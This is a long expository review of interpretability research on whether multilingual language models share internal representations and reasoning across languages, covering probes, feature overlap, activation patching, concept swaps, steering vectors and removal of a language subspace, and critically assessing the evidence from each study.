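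The same question produced similar hidden-state patterns in different languages. A scenario and its mathematical equivalent also produced similar patterns, even after the team controlled for similarities in the input and output. This is better evidence about reasoning than a comparison of translated sentences, because the two versions share a solution but little wording. Yet accuracy on the scenarios differed significantly between languages. The states can be similar overall and still differ in a small part that determines whether the model gives the tempting wrong answer.

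In Qwen and Gemma, similarity followed a U shape across the layers. It was lowest in the middle layers, where Wu and colleagues found translations to be closest relative to their baseline. Llama did not show the U shape. The studies used different measures, so their results don't contradict each other outright, but they make it risky to conclude from similarity scores that a universal component sits in the middle layers.

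### Overlap of active features

Hidden states can also be compared by their parts. A researcher lists the features that become active on a text and on its translation, and computes the intersection over union:

overlap = features active in both / features active in at least one

If 100 features are active on an English paragraph, 80 are active on its French translation, and 60 are active on both, then 120 features are active on at least one of the two, and the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. The same formula works for neurons, the individual units inside a layer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) preferred features because they think most neurons perform several unrelated functions.

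"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" studied Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a trained decomposition with 30 million features. Claude translated paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese, and the researchers recorded every feature that became active anywhere in each paragraph. For each layer and pair of languages, they compared the overlap in active features between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

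In the first and last layers, most features were specific to one language, but translations shared many more features in the middle layers. Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku's proportion of shared features was more than twice the smaller model's. The increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, and shared spellings can't explain it for these pairs because they have no common alphabet.

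Longer texts may activate more features by accident, which could inflate the overlap. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that overlap did rise with length. The researchers then compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more, even though they were not longer on average. Among unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Accidental activations should not have changed the overlap in opposite directions, so the researchers think that the model builds up a fuller representation of the content as it reads. They describe these results as preliminary.

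A shared feature is more specific evidence than a high cosine similarity, because the same identifiable part of the state responds in both languages. But the measurement ignores when a feature was active and how strongly. Translated paragraphs about football should share features for football, teams and scores whether or not the model draws the same conclusions from each version.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the multilingual features had stronger direct connections to English output words than to French or Chinese ones. They describe Haiku as having "a multilingual representation in which English is the default output".

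### Probes that cross languages

A researcher who wants to know whether a state contains a particular piece of information can train a linear probe:

prediction = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researcher adjusts w and b, but not the model, until the predictions match known labels. If a probe trained on English states also works on Swahili states, the model encodes the information along similar directions in both languages.

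Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026) trained probes to predict how hard a math problem was for people. They translated about 4,000 American competition problems into 20 languages and tested each probe on problems left out of its training. The table shows how closely the predicted order of difficulty matched the real order in Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

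| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Rank correlation | Average best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe tested in its own language | 0.82 | 30 |
| Probe tested in another language | 0.78 | 16 |

Transfer to other languages depended heavily on the choice of layer. It fell by 0.18 at the late layer that suited the probe's own language. Using the middle layer instead lowered performance in the probe's own language by only 0.01. Civelli and colleagues conclude that the model first forms a language-independent estimate of difficulty and later makes it language-specific.

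The same split appeared in Qwen3-8B, but both peaks came in the first half of the network, at about layers 9 and 14 of 36. The later, language-specific stage is therefore not always close to the output. Competition problems keep their numbers and formulas in translation, so some of the transfer may come from this shared notation.

How well a probe transfers between languages depends on the property it detects as well as on the languages. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained to recognise grammatical English sentences also worked to some extent in Swedish, Russian, Japanese and other languages, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) used probes to predict whether a model knew the answer to a question. Probes from languages with plenty of training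 text transferred poorly to low-resource languages, and Khmer, a low-resource language, had some of the best relative transfer.

Poor transfer may mean that the probe was poor in its original language. Rahbar trained probes for subject–verb agreement in 17 languages and found that they transferred worse between languages with less similar grammar, with a correlation of −0.66 between grammatical distance and transfer. But in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, which were among the five most distant languages, the probes did no better than guessing even in their own language. Without these four, the correlation shrank to −0.47, which halves the share of the variation that distance explains. Leaving them out also removed most of the long distances, so it is unclear from these data how much of the original trend came from bad probes.

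Even a probe that transfers perfectly shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. A probe might detect from the kitten problem's hidden state that the problem calls for multiplication, while the model just adds up all the numbers. Civelli and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that only experiments in English have shown that the difficulty signal affects behaviour.

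Rahbar did test whether the agreement directions had an effect. In 223 of 272 ordered pairs of languages, adding one language's direction to the model's states while it processed the other language strengthened its preference for grammatical sentences more than adding a random direction of the same size did. So the directions work across languages, but the evidence that they work better between similar languages disappeared under a fairer test. Treating the 272 pairs as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006 for this trend. The pairs are not independent, because each language appears in 32 of them, and treating the 17 languages as the units raised the p-value to 0.155. How well a probe transferred between languages therefore did not reliably predict how well its direction would steer the model.

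### Closeness to English and correct answers

If a model solves problems in a space that leans towards English, it should do better on questions whose hidden states are close to those of their English versions. Models do tend to be more accurate in languages that are closer to English overall, but those languages also tend to have more training text, which could explain both the closeness and the accuracy. Ravisankar and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing questions within a language. They separated the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in both English and another language from those it got right only in English.

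For each question, they checked whether the text with each possible answer was closer to its own translation than to a translation with a different answer. In the invented example, if topics A and B stand for two answers, the states pass because 0.93 is more than 0.85. A stricter version also requires translations to be closer to each other than texts with different answers in the same language are. The example fails this version because the cosine is 0.93 for both kinds of pair. At layer 14, 92.9 percent of Hindi questions in a story-completion test passed the looser version, but only 64.9 percent passed the stricter one. One question that passed only the looser version was about a medical student who fails a test by one point and keeps studying, with two possible endings: she gave up, or she later passed.

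Ravisankar and colleagues used these two measures and a third that compares whole questions. Closeness to English predicts accuracy, but weakly. In 30 of 33 combinations of language, test and measure, questions that the model got right in both languages were closer to English, and the difference was statistically significant in 8. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results, but the 33 results overlap a good deal because the three measures use the same questions.

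A close match to English may not cause higher accuracy, either. A question in clear, common wording could be easier both to answer and to match to English. To test for a causal effect, the team used activation patching on 148 reading questions that the model had answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. Copying the English hidden state into the Italian run at layer 14, at the second-to-last token, corrected 68.9 percent of the answers. Some corrections could have come from copying the answer's letter, so the team repeated the experiment with unrelated English questions that had the same correct letter. For 41.2 percent of the questions, only the state from the matching question corrected the answer.

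These corrections show that the later layers can use an English state to answer an Italian question. It is less certain that a mismatch between the Italian and English states caused the mistakes. The English run led to the right answer, so by layer 14 its state may already have encoded which option fitted the passage. The control rules out that the corrections came from copying the answer's letter, but they could still have come from copying this information.

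### Representations that differ between languages

Developers train a model to be a single assistant. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested whether that assistant has the same character in every language, using Qwen3-32B. They had the model answer 50 questions, first as itself and then in 30 roles such as soldier, shaman and journalist. They subtracted the average hidden state for its role-played answers from the average for its normal answers, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis. They computed this axis separately in 31 languages.

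| Axis compared with the English one | Cosine |
|---|---|
| A second English run | 0.969 |
| Spanish, the closest language | 0.911 |
| Average of 11 high-resource languages | 0.846 |
| Average of 10 medium-resource languages | 0.777 |
| Chinese | 0.621 |
| Average of 9 low-resource languages | 0.577 |
| Swahili, the most distant language | 0.378 |

The second English run is a baseline for how much the axis varies by chance. Two Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, so noise explains little of the gap between Swahili and English. The standard correction for noise would raise Swahili's cosine from 0.378 to only about 0.41. Two random directions among thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so even the Swahili axis overlaps substantially with the English one. The axes also have related content. When Yoo and colleagues broke each axis down with the Jacobian lens, the leading word was "recommendations"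 or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages.

Similarity to the English axis rose with a language's share of the web. Part of this could be a side effect of the method, since the model stayed fully in role in 82 percent of answers in high-resource languages but only 38 percent in low-resource ones. But the trend persisted when the team included all the answers. Nobody checked the machine-translated prompts by hand, and translation errors may also have affected some languages more than others.

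The Chinese result is hard to explain by a lack of data, because Qwen's developer is Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model learned to act as a more rule-bound assistant in Chinese. If so, languages can differ because of the content of their training text as well as its amount.

The differences in direction had only modest effects on behaviour. In a test in nine languages, pushing the model away from its assistant character along a language's own axis changed the measured behaviour by 2.1 percentage points more than pushing it along the English axis. A persona also differs from a method of inference, and how an assistant talks can reasonably vary with the language.

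The evidence from grammar is similarly mixed. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages, focusing on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The models reused some heads across languages, especially where the languages required the same operation. Arithmetic and logic should be good candidates for sharing if this pattern holds beyond grammar, because their operations don't depend on the language.

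### Similar states with different roles

A feature can be active in several languages but matter in only some of them. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three. They then exchanged features between prompts to test their roles directly. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise found that greater similarity did not consistently make features interchangeable on math problems.

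In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap can be. They looked for features that start a translation in two of Google's models, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, 22 features recurred in all four settings they tested, each with a different combination of English, Chinese and Japanese. They then doubled each feature's activity or set it to zero. If a feature starts translation, doubling its activity should improve the translation and setting it to zero should harm it.

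In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 did both in all four settings. Doubling it also improved translation in all 23 settings, including those with no English, by 1.0 to 7.5 points on a standard quality score. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects.

Gemma 3 also had one feature that stood out, though less sharply, and six others showed the same pattern more weakly. Removing yet another feature lowered performance by 10 to 20 points in all four settings, but doubling it also did harm, so it didn't fit the team's definition of a feature that starts translation. It clearly mattered in every language combination, perhaps for some other part of the task. In a count of recurring features, it would have been counted as equally shared with the translation feature and the ones that had almost no effect.

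## Exchanging concepts and operations between languages inside the model

A feature can be active in every language a model handles and still have almost no effect on the model's output, as was true of most of the recurring translation features in Gemma 2. Comparing internal states can't reveal this, so to find out whether a model uses what its languages have in common, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what happens to the answer.

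If copying a state from a German run into a French one changes the answer as predicted, the later layers must be able to use that state. But interventions can also mislead. The copied state may already contain the finished answer, so that the second run only has to output it. A strong intervention can put the model in states it never reaches by itself. And a model that can use a state copied from another language may normally reach its answers another way. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what the researchers exchanged, how strongly they had to intervene and what they used as a control.

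### Moving a word's meaning

The simplest thing to exchange is the meaning of a single word. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave the smallest Llama 2 model pairs of translation prompts. Each prompt had five worked examples followed by a word to translate. In one pair, the source prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state of the last token from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time, and let the target run finish.

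| Layer at which they copied the state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17–31 | libro ("book" in Italian) |

The pattern comes from 200 such pairs. Copying the last token's state before layer 12 made no difference, presumably because it held no information about the translation yet. Between layers 12 and 16, copying the state switched the output to Italian, but the concept still came from the prompt it was copied into. In later layers, copying transferred both the language and the concept. In this task, then, the model determines the output language before the concept.

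The model may represent the concept of a book separately from any language, and add the language when it writes. Or it may have only "book in German", "book in French" and so on, with a separate translation routine for every pair of languages. The representation would be language-agnostic only in the first case.

To move the concept without the language, Dumas and colleagues copied the state from a different position, the last token of the word to translate, at a chosen layer and all later ones. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "book", as long as the copying started by about layer 15. Both explanations allow for this, so they needed a test that would separate the two. They took the states for "book" from five source prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages, and inserted the average. If the concept is separate from the language, then

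average of the five states = book + average of the five language parts

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are fused, the average is a jumble of five different things, none of them French, and a French-to-Chinese routine should struggle with it. The probability of the correct Chinese word should fall. In fact it rose.

Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the variety of languages mattered. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, since each state contains the concept plus some error, and averaging partly cancels the errors. They found the same improvement in other models, including the largest Llama 2 model, Mistral 7B, and Aya 23 8B, which was trained to be multilingual.

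The Chinese result is slightly weakened because Chinese was one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from the very word the model had to write. A further experiment avoids this problem. The team inserted averaged states into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition, using source prompts that contained no English for English definitions and no French for French ones. The model's definitions were about as good as those it gave when prompted with the word directly, or better.

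This is good evidence that these models can use a word's meaning without knowing which language it came from. But the words were simple, and many named things one could draw. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Translating "book" also requires only preserving the concept, while inference requires deriving something new from it.

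### The parts of an antonym

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence about the opposite of "small" in three languages. They diagrammed which features influenced which, then tested the diagram by changing the features in the original model. They separately exchanged the operation (finding an opposite), the operand (the concept "small") and the output language.

| What they exchanged | Where the features were | New answer |
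|---|---|---|
| Operation: "opposite" for "synonym" | middle layers, last token | a synonym of "small" |
| Operand: "small" for "hot" | early layers, on the word itself | the opposite of "hot" |
| Output language | first few layers, last token | the same answer in another language |

The synonym features and the "hot" features both came from English prompts. When the team inserted them into the French and Chinese runs, the answers changed as intended and stayed in French and Chinese. If Haiku had a separate routine for finding opposites in each language, there would be no obvious reason for synonym features from an English prompt to affect the French one.

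Exchanging the operation required amplifying features well beyond their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and inserted the synonym features at six times the activity they had in the English synonym prompt. The answer switched at about four times that activity. This threshold was about the same in English, French and Chinese, so a poor fit between English features and the other languages can't be the main reason it was so high. The features may capture only part of what the model uses to represent the operation. Still, nobody can be sure that a model altered this strongly works as it would on an ordinary request.

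The diagram also has a gap in the middle. The team's method treats as fixed which earlier tokens each attention head draws on, but the antonym features seem to get from "small" to "large" largely by changing this. The diagram therefore can't show the step that most resembles an inference. The experiments show that the inputs to this step can be exchanged between languages and that its results are right in each language. They don't show whether the same heads carry it out in the same way.

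English also has a special position in the circuit, partly because the shared features connect more strongly to English words. In addition, an English opening quotation mark activates features that suppress a second set of features, which would otherwise inhibit "large" and promote its equivalents in other languages. The English context therefore acts mostly by removing this inhibition, and the shared features then lead to the English word by default.

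The antonym circuit was chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists in some contexts, without claiming that it is typical. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tried to repeat the study on Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded only in part. It used 54 prompts, covering six words in nine languages, and analysed individual neurons instead of trained features. It found neurons for the prompt's language, for the word's meaning and for the scale on which the word and its opposite lie, such as size, but no single neuron for "opposite" across languages. Llama may spread the operation over many neurons, or carry it out mainly in its attention heads, where this analysis would have missed it.

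A shared circuit can also fail when it receives too little input. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), a model gave the wrong opposite of "men" in Arabic because a group of features for men and women was not active enough. Boosting that group corrected the answer.

### Swapping "big" for "long" and "Spanish" for "French"

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the Jacobian lens. The lens assigns each vocabulary word a direction in the hidden states, which makes it possible to write to a state as well as read it. For a pair of words, the researchers measure how much of each direction the state contains, then exchange the two amounts:

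new state = old state + V × (swapped amounts − original amounts)

Here V holds the two words' directions. If a state contains 8 units of "big" and 1 of "long", it ends up with 1 of "big" and 8 of "long", and nothing else in it changes. This is more targeted than copying a whole state, which may also carry over information other than the concept.

When the Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of 小 ("small"), swapping the concepts "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" inside Sonnet changed its answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

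The result fits the team's view that Sonnet in some sense thinks in English, but the directions need not be specifically English. Lens labels depend partly on the texts used to fit the lens, and the direction for "big" probably overlaps with the one for 大, since both words should become more likely when the model represents bigness. Swapping the English directions would then partly swap the Chinese ones too. Swapping the Chinese directions at the same strength would help show whether English has a special role. Either way, the Chinese answer depends on a representation that the model also uses for English text, though this result comes from only one prompt.

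In a more surprising experiment, the team gave Sonnet a short passage in a language such as Spanish, without naming the language, followed by a task. They then swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" across the tokens of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
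| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the answers about the language changed to match the swap in essentially every trial, but the continuation and detection tasks were almost unaffected. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, so the name's presence did not indicate whether the model was using it.

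Sonnet seems to represent the language of a text in at least two ways. It can reason from one to infer an author or a currency. Another keeps the vocabulary and grammar Spanish, and the swap did not affect it. A model can therefore combine a shared component for inference with language-specific patterns for producing text, and an experiment on one may miss the other. Eight passages is a small sample, but the effect was close to all or nothing. The swap covered only the question, which may matter because the passage itself was still Spanish in every respect, and a model continuing it can pick up the language directly from those tokens.

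### Why English steering vectors work better

The case for an English-centred space rests partly on the finding by Schut and colleagues that steering vectors made from English text generally worked best, even better than vectors from the output language. To steer one of their four models towards love, for instance, they computed

steering vector = state for "love" − state for "hate"

and added a multiple of it to the hidden states as the model wrote. A further vector pushed the output towards a chosen language. Their dataset had 72 target words, each with ten example sentences and ten prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They counted an attempt as successful if the target word appeared and the text did not collapse into stuttering or nonsense.

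The advantage of English could come from less noisy vectors rather than an English-centred space. A vector made from a few sentences contains their topic and a good deal of noise specific to those sentences. Models handle English best, so they may represent the topic more clearly and consistently in English sentences than in Dutch ones. The English vector would then be a better estimate of a language-independent direction. The averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues makes this more plausible, because it suggests that states from any one language contain errors that averaging across languages can reduce.

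More text would help distinguish the two explanations. If noise is the problem, a Dutch vector made from a thousand sentences should work as well as the English one, and so should an average over French, German and Mandarin. English should also have its largest advantage in languages a model has hardly seen. If the models' concepts lean towards English, the English vector should still work better however much text goes into the others. Under either explanation, the languages almost certainly have something in common, since English vectors can steer Mandarin text.

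The size of the advantage may also depend on the task. Wu and colleagues, who steered only between positive and negative sentiment, found that steering with English worked about as well as steering with the output language. Schut and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them in open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable. Translating a single word has one right answer, so a model may handle it differently.

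### When the language and the content become fixed

If the default towards English means that a model commits to English words early and translates them at the end, English should take effect before the output language does. *Language Defaults Before Content*, by Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer, maps these stages in three models. Qian and Scherrer chose texts that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to English. They then copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

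A better translation after the copy could mean that the copied state supplied either the content of the text or something general, such as an instruction to write English. To find out which, Qian and Scherrer repeated the copy with a state from an unrelated text, and with the average state over all the texts. If the state from an unrelated text improves the translation just as much, the content can't be responsible.

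| Layer at which the copied state takes effect | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content transfers | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Total layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |

In Gemma, copying at layer 15 raised the similarity to a correct English translation by 8 points on a 100-point scale, and copying at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. Copying from an unrelated text worked equally well. The content began to matter at layer 17. For pairs where both directions had the same target language, copying from the matching text improved the translation slightly, while copying from the unrelated text made it worse.

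A multiple-choice reading test also pointed to layer 17. The team used questions the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the state from the successful run produced 22 percent correct answers at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17, while a state from an unrelated question kept accuracy near the 25 percent expected by chance. Layer 17 is therefore less likely to matter only for translation.

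The last row of the table is less certain than the others. A copied state switched the output to English in 68 to 94 percent of cases, but it switched Ukrainian to Russian in only 8 percent of cases and Nynorsk to Swedish in 12 percent. Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token's state, and other tokens may carry much of the information about which of two similar languages to write.

Calling the early stage an English default is partly an interpretation. The prompts that supplied the states asked for English, so the experiment shows only that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for, say, Russian. It looks like a default because the logit-lens readings showed English words rising in the middle layers even when the target was Nynorsk.

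The order doesn't quite match the one in Llama 2, where the choice of Italian came before the concept. But Italian has plenty of training text and uses the Latin script, and the layer map also puts such languages in the early group. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall in which the content came before the language. It seems unwise to look for one order that holds for every task and language.

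The map also shows when information reaches the last token, which may be well after the model has computed it. So the state that corrected answers in the reading test may already have contained the right letter.

### Similar features that don't exchange well

All these exchanges worked at least some of the time. Bogdanov and Huang used math problems to test whether similarity between two languages inside a model means that their parts can be exchanged. They had five small models solve school problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it got right in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202. Without changing the models, they then broke down the hidden states from the reasoning traces into features in two ways. The plain version was trained only to reconstruct the states. The aligned version was also trained to give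 similar features to the same problem in different languages.

For each problem, they took the features that were active in two languages and replaced their values in one language's run with their values in the other's. If the features are interchangeable, this should barely change the model's next-token prediction. They measured the change per exchanged feature, after subtracting the change caused by an exchange within one language.

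| Model | Features shared between languages (plain version) | Layers where the aligned version exchanged better |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

The aligned version made the languages look more similar at nearly every layer of every model, but it made their features easier to exchange at only half of the layers (39 of 78). In Llama, which had the largest gain in similarity, features became harder to exchange at most layers. Gemma had by far the most shared features to begin with, yet exchanging them changed the most likely next token in 18 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 9 to 18 percent in Llama. This is partly because Gemma had many more features to exchange. Still, the results show that a list of features active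 in both languages is a poor guide to whether one language can use the other's values.

Even the Qwen results, where the method did better in every comparison, need careful interpretation, because dividing by the number of features favors a method that finds more of them. At layer 17 of the smaller Qwen model, the disturbance per feature fell by more than a third, but the number of exchanged features grew to about two and a half times as many, so the total disturbance rose by roughly half.

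These results don't show that the models reason separately in each language. In 25 of 28 comparisons, values from the same problem in another language disturbed the model less than values from a different problem or shuffled values, so the shared features carry some information about the particular problem. An exchange could also fail even if the reasoning is shared, because the matched positions may fall at different steps. Traces in different languages have different lengths, so Bogdanov and Huang matched positions by counting back from the end. Two hundred tokens before the end, the Russian trace may be multiplying while the English one is already adding up the total.

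The features shared most consistently responded to the ends of sentences, phrases that introduce an answer and markers of a new step, so they were not especially mathematical either. The strongest were concentrated near the end of the trace, where the model has usually finished the calculation and is about to state the result.

### From one step to several

Most of the successful exchanges between languages involved a single word and at most one operation on it. They are strong evidence against English-centric models having wholly separate machinery for each language, but we can infer much less from them about a problem like the one with the kittens, where the model has to work out that Patchy's litter is 21, keep that number, and add it to two others.

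There is good evidence that models take such steps internally, but most of it comes from work within one language. Gurnee and colleagues asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle term changed the answer to match 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

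The direction for "ant" might already contain a bit of "6", so the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle term worked about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. It would be useful to have the same kind of result between languages, by replacing the direction for "spider" in a Swahili question with the direction for "ant" from an English one.

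In another experiment, the team swapped countries, months, animals and number words inside the model for sixteen kinds of question, such as the capital or the language of a country. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may compute with small numbers somewhere the lens doesn't reach, or its working representation of "seven" may not match the direction for the word. Either possibility makes it risky to extend the findings on "big" and "small" to arithmetic.

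When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions from Sonnet's states, its performance on school math fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. They think the written steps partly substitute for the internal states. A model that has written "Patchy has 21" no longer needs to hold the 21 internally, and its next step starts from text in a particular language.

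*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a multi-step exchange between languages. The study used two-step factual questions in eight languages, mainly with Qwen2.5 7B. When asked for the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen, the model answered Washington in the English run but Toronto in the Italian one. Neurons for the United States were active in the English run, and neurons for Canada were active in the Italian run. When the team amplified the "America" neurons tenfold and suppressed the "Canada" neurons in the Italian run, the answer changed to Washington.

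Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had the necessary knowledge in Italian but failed to retrieve it because attention heads shared by both languages attended to the wrong place. The intervention supports a narrower conclusion, because the researchers supplied the result of the first step themselves by amplifying "America". The correction shows that the second step, from a country to its capital, can start from the same neurons in Italian as in English, but not that the model knew Faris's nationality when asked in Italian. Confusing the country with Canada also wouldn't fully explain the original mistake, since the capital of Canada is Ottawa.

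They have broader evidence that the languages share parts of the circuit. Of the ten attention heads that mattered most, 70 percent were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Switching off the 40 most important heads reduced accuracy almost to zero, whereas switching off random ones had hardly any effect. Retraining only those 40 heads on 2,000 Japanese questions doubled accuracy in Japanese, from 10 to 20 percent, and also raised it in the other seven languages, though only by 0.4 to 4.4 points.

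The gains outside Japanese are expected if the languages share a routine for such questions, but they are weaker evidence that the 40 heads contain it. When Sun and colleagues retrained 100 of the least important heads, average accuracy still rose by 2.2 points, compared with 3.3 for the top 40. Much of the benefit may have come from practice with this type of question, whichever heads the training changed. Accuracy was also low everywhere. Before retraining, the model answered only 23 percent of the questions correctly in English, so most had no successful English run to compare with.

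## Removing language signals and exchanging layers

Exchanging a word or a fact between languages leaves most of a model's computation unchanged. Some researchers have therefore made much larger changes, such as weakening the signals that identify the language or replacing ten layers at once, and measured the effect on standard reasoning tests.

### Estimating a language subspace and removing it

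*When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from brain research suggesting that people reason largely without the brain areas that process language. If language models work similarly, the signals that identify a language might interfere with reasoning, and weakening them should help.

To find these signals, they ran 7,500 competition math problems through each model in English and in ten machine-translated versions. At every layer, they averaged the last token's hidden state over all the problems in a language, which gave eleven averages. The problems were the same, so the differences between the averages should come mostly from the language. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the averages into a part they all share and a few directions that account for the differences. Together, these directions form the language subspace. The edit subtracts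 some or all of the part of a hidden state that lies in it:

new state = h − λ × U Uᵀ h

Here h is the hidden state, and the columns of U are the language directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. U Uᵀ h is the part of h that lies in the subspace, and λ is the fraction of that part to remove.

Suppose a state has only two numbers, one for the problem and one for the language, so that U is the single direction (0, 1). The kitten problem might be (4, 3) in Swahili and (4, −1) in English. With λ = 1, both become (4, 0). With λ = 0.3, they become (4, 2.1) and (4, −0.7), which are 30 percent closer together.

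This works cleanly here because the language direction contains nothing about the problem. If the estimated direction were (0.6, 0.8) instead, removing it would turn (5, 0), a state with only problem content, into (3.2, −2.4). A direction estimated from a real model could easily include problem content, because the averages differ in anything that varies consistently between languages, including how clearly the model represents the math.

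Zhao and colleagues tested ten open models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Languages | Average gain, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | grade-school math | 11 | 0.5 to 3.5 points |
| XWinograd | working out what a word refers to | 5 | 1.0 to 5.9 points |
| M-MMLU | multiple-choice knowledge questions | 8 | 0.5 to 4.0 points |

Removing the language signal in the low and middle layers improved accuracy and left the output language fairly stable, while removing it in the upper layers often made the models stop answering in the language of the question. For the main results, the team therefore weakened the signal in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper ones. Removing too much of it could also change the output language. In QwQ-32B, strong removal raised accuracy in Thai by more than 10 points but reduced the share of output in Thai from about 90 percent to below 40.

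The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team searched a range of edit strengths for the best results. Some gains are also tiny. One model's score on Swahili math doubled, but only from 8 to 16 correct answers out of 250. Baselines can also be unstable. Zhao and colleagues give the smaller Qwen 2.5 model's unedited Russian score as 60.8 percent in one comparison and 71.2 percent in another, though the edited score is 73.6 percent in both.

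English accuracy on XWinograd rose in nine of the ten models, by as much as 5 points. This is also odd, because English should have gained little if the edit worked by bringing other languages closer to it.

### What the edit leaves behind

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) checked whether the edit removes the language signal. They removed the whole estimated subspace at one layer at a time in four models, then trained new probes to identify the language from what remained. The probes were right more than 99.7 percent of the time. In three of the models, probes trained on unedited states did much worse on edited ones, so the edit disturbs the language signal. But plenty of information about the language remains in other directions, so a gain in the model's accuracy after the edit can't show that it reasons without that information.

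A model may also score higher because it has switched to English. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5 7B and counted how many answers were both correct and in the language of the question.

| MGSM, 11 languages | Correct | In the question's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Most accurate edit | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Best edit for both together | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

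Only three versions improved the combined score. The best one removed a single direction, and the team chose it using the same problems they used to measure it. Answers were also limited to 512 tokens. In Telugu, 79 percent of the unedited model's answers reached that limit, so a model that switched to a language that needs fewer tokens could score higher just by finishing its answers.

Punglia and colleagues also improved accuracy by changing only the prompt. They left the problem in its own language and replaced the worked examples and answer cue with English ones. The gains were 1 to 7 points, depending on the model, and most models largely switched to English. When they told one model, GLM-Z1, to answer in the original language, it mostly did. Its combined score was then 2 points higher than with the original prompt in one run and 2 points lower in another.

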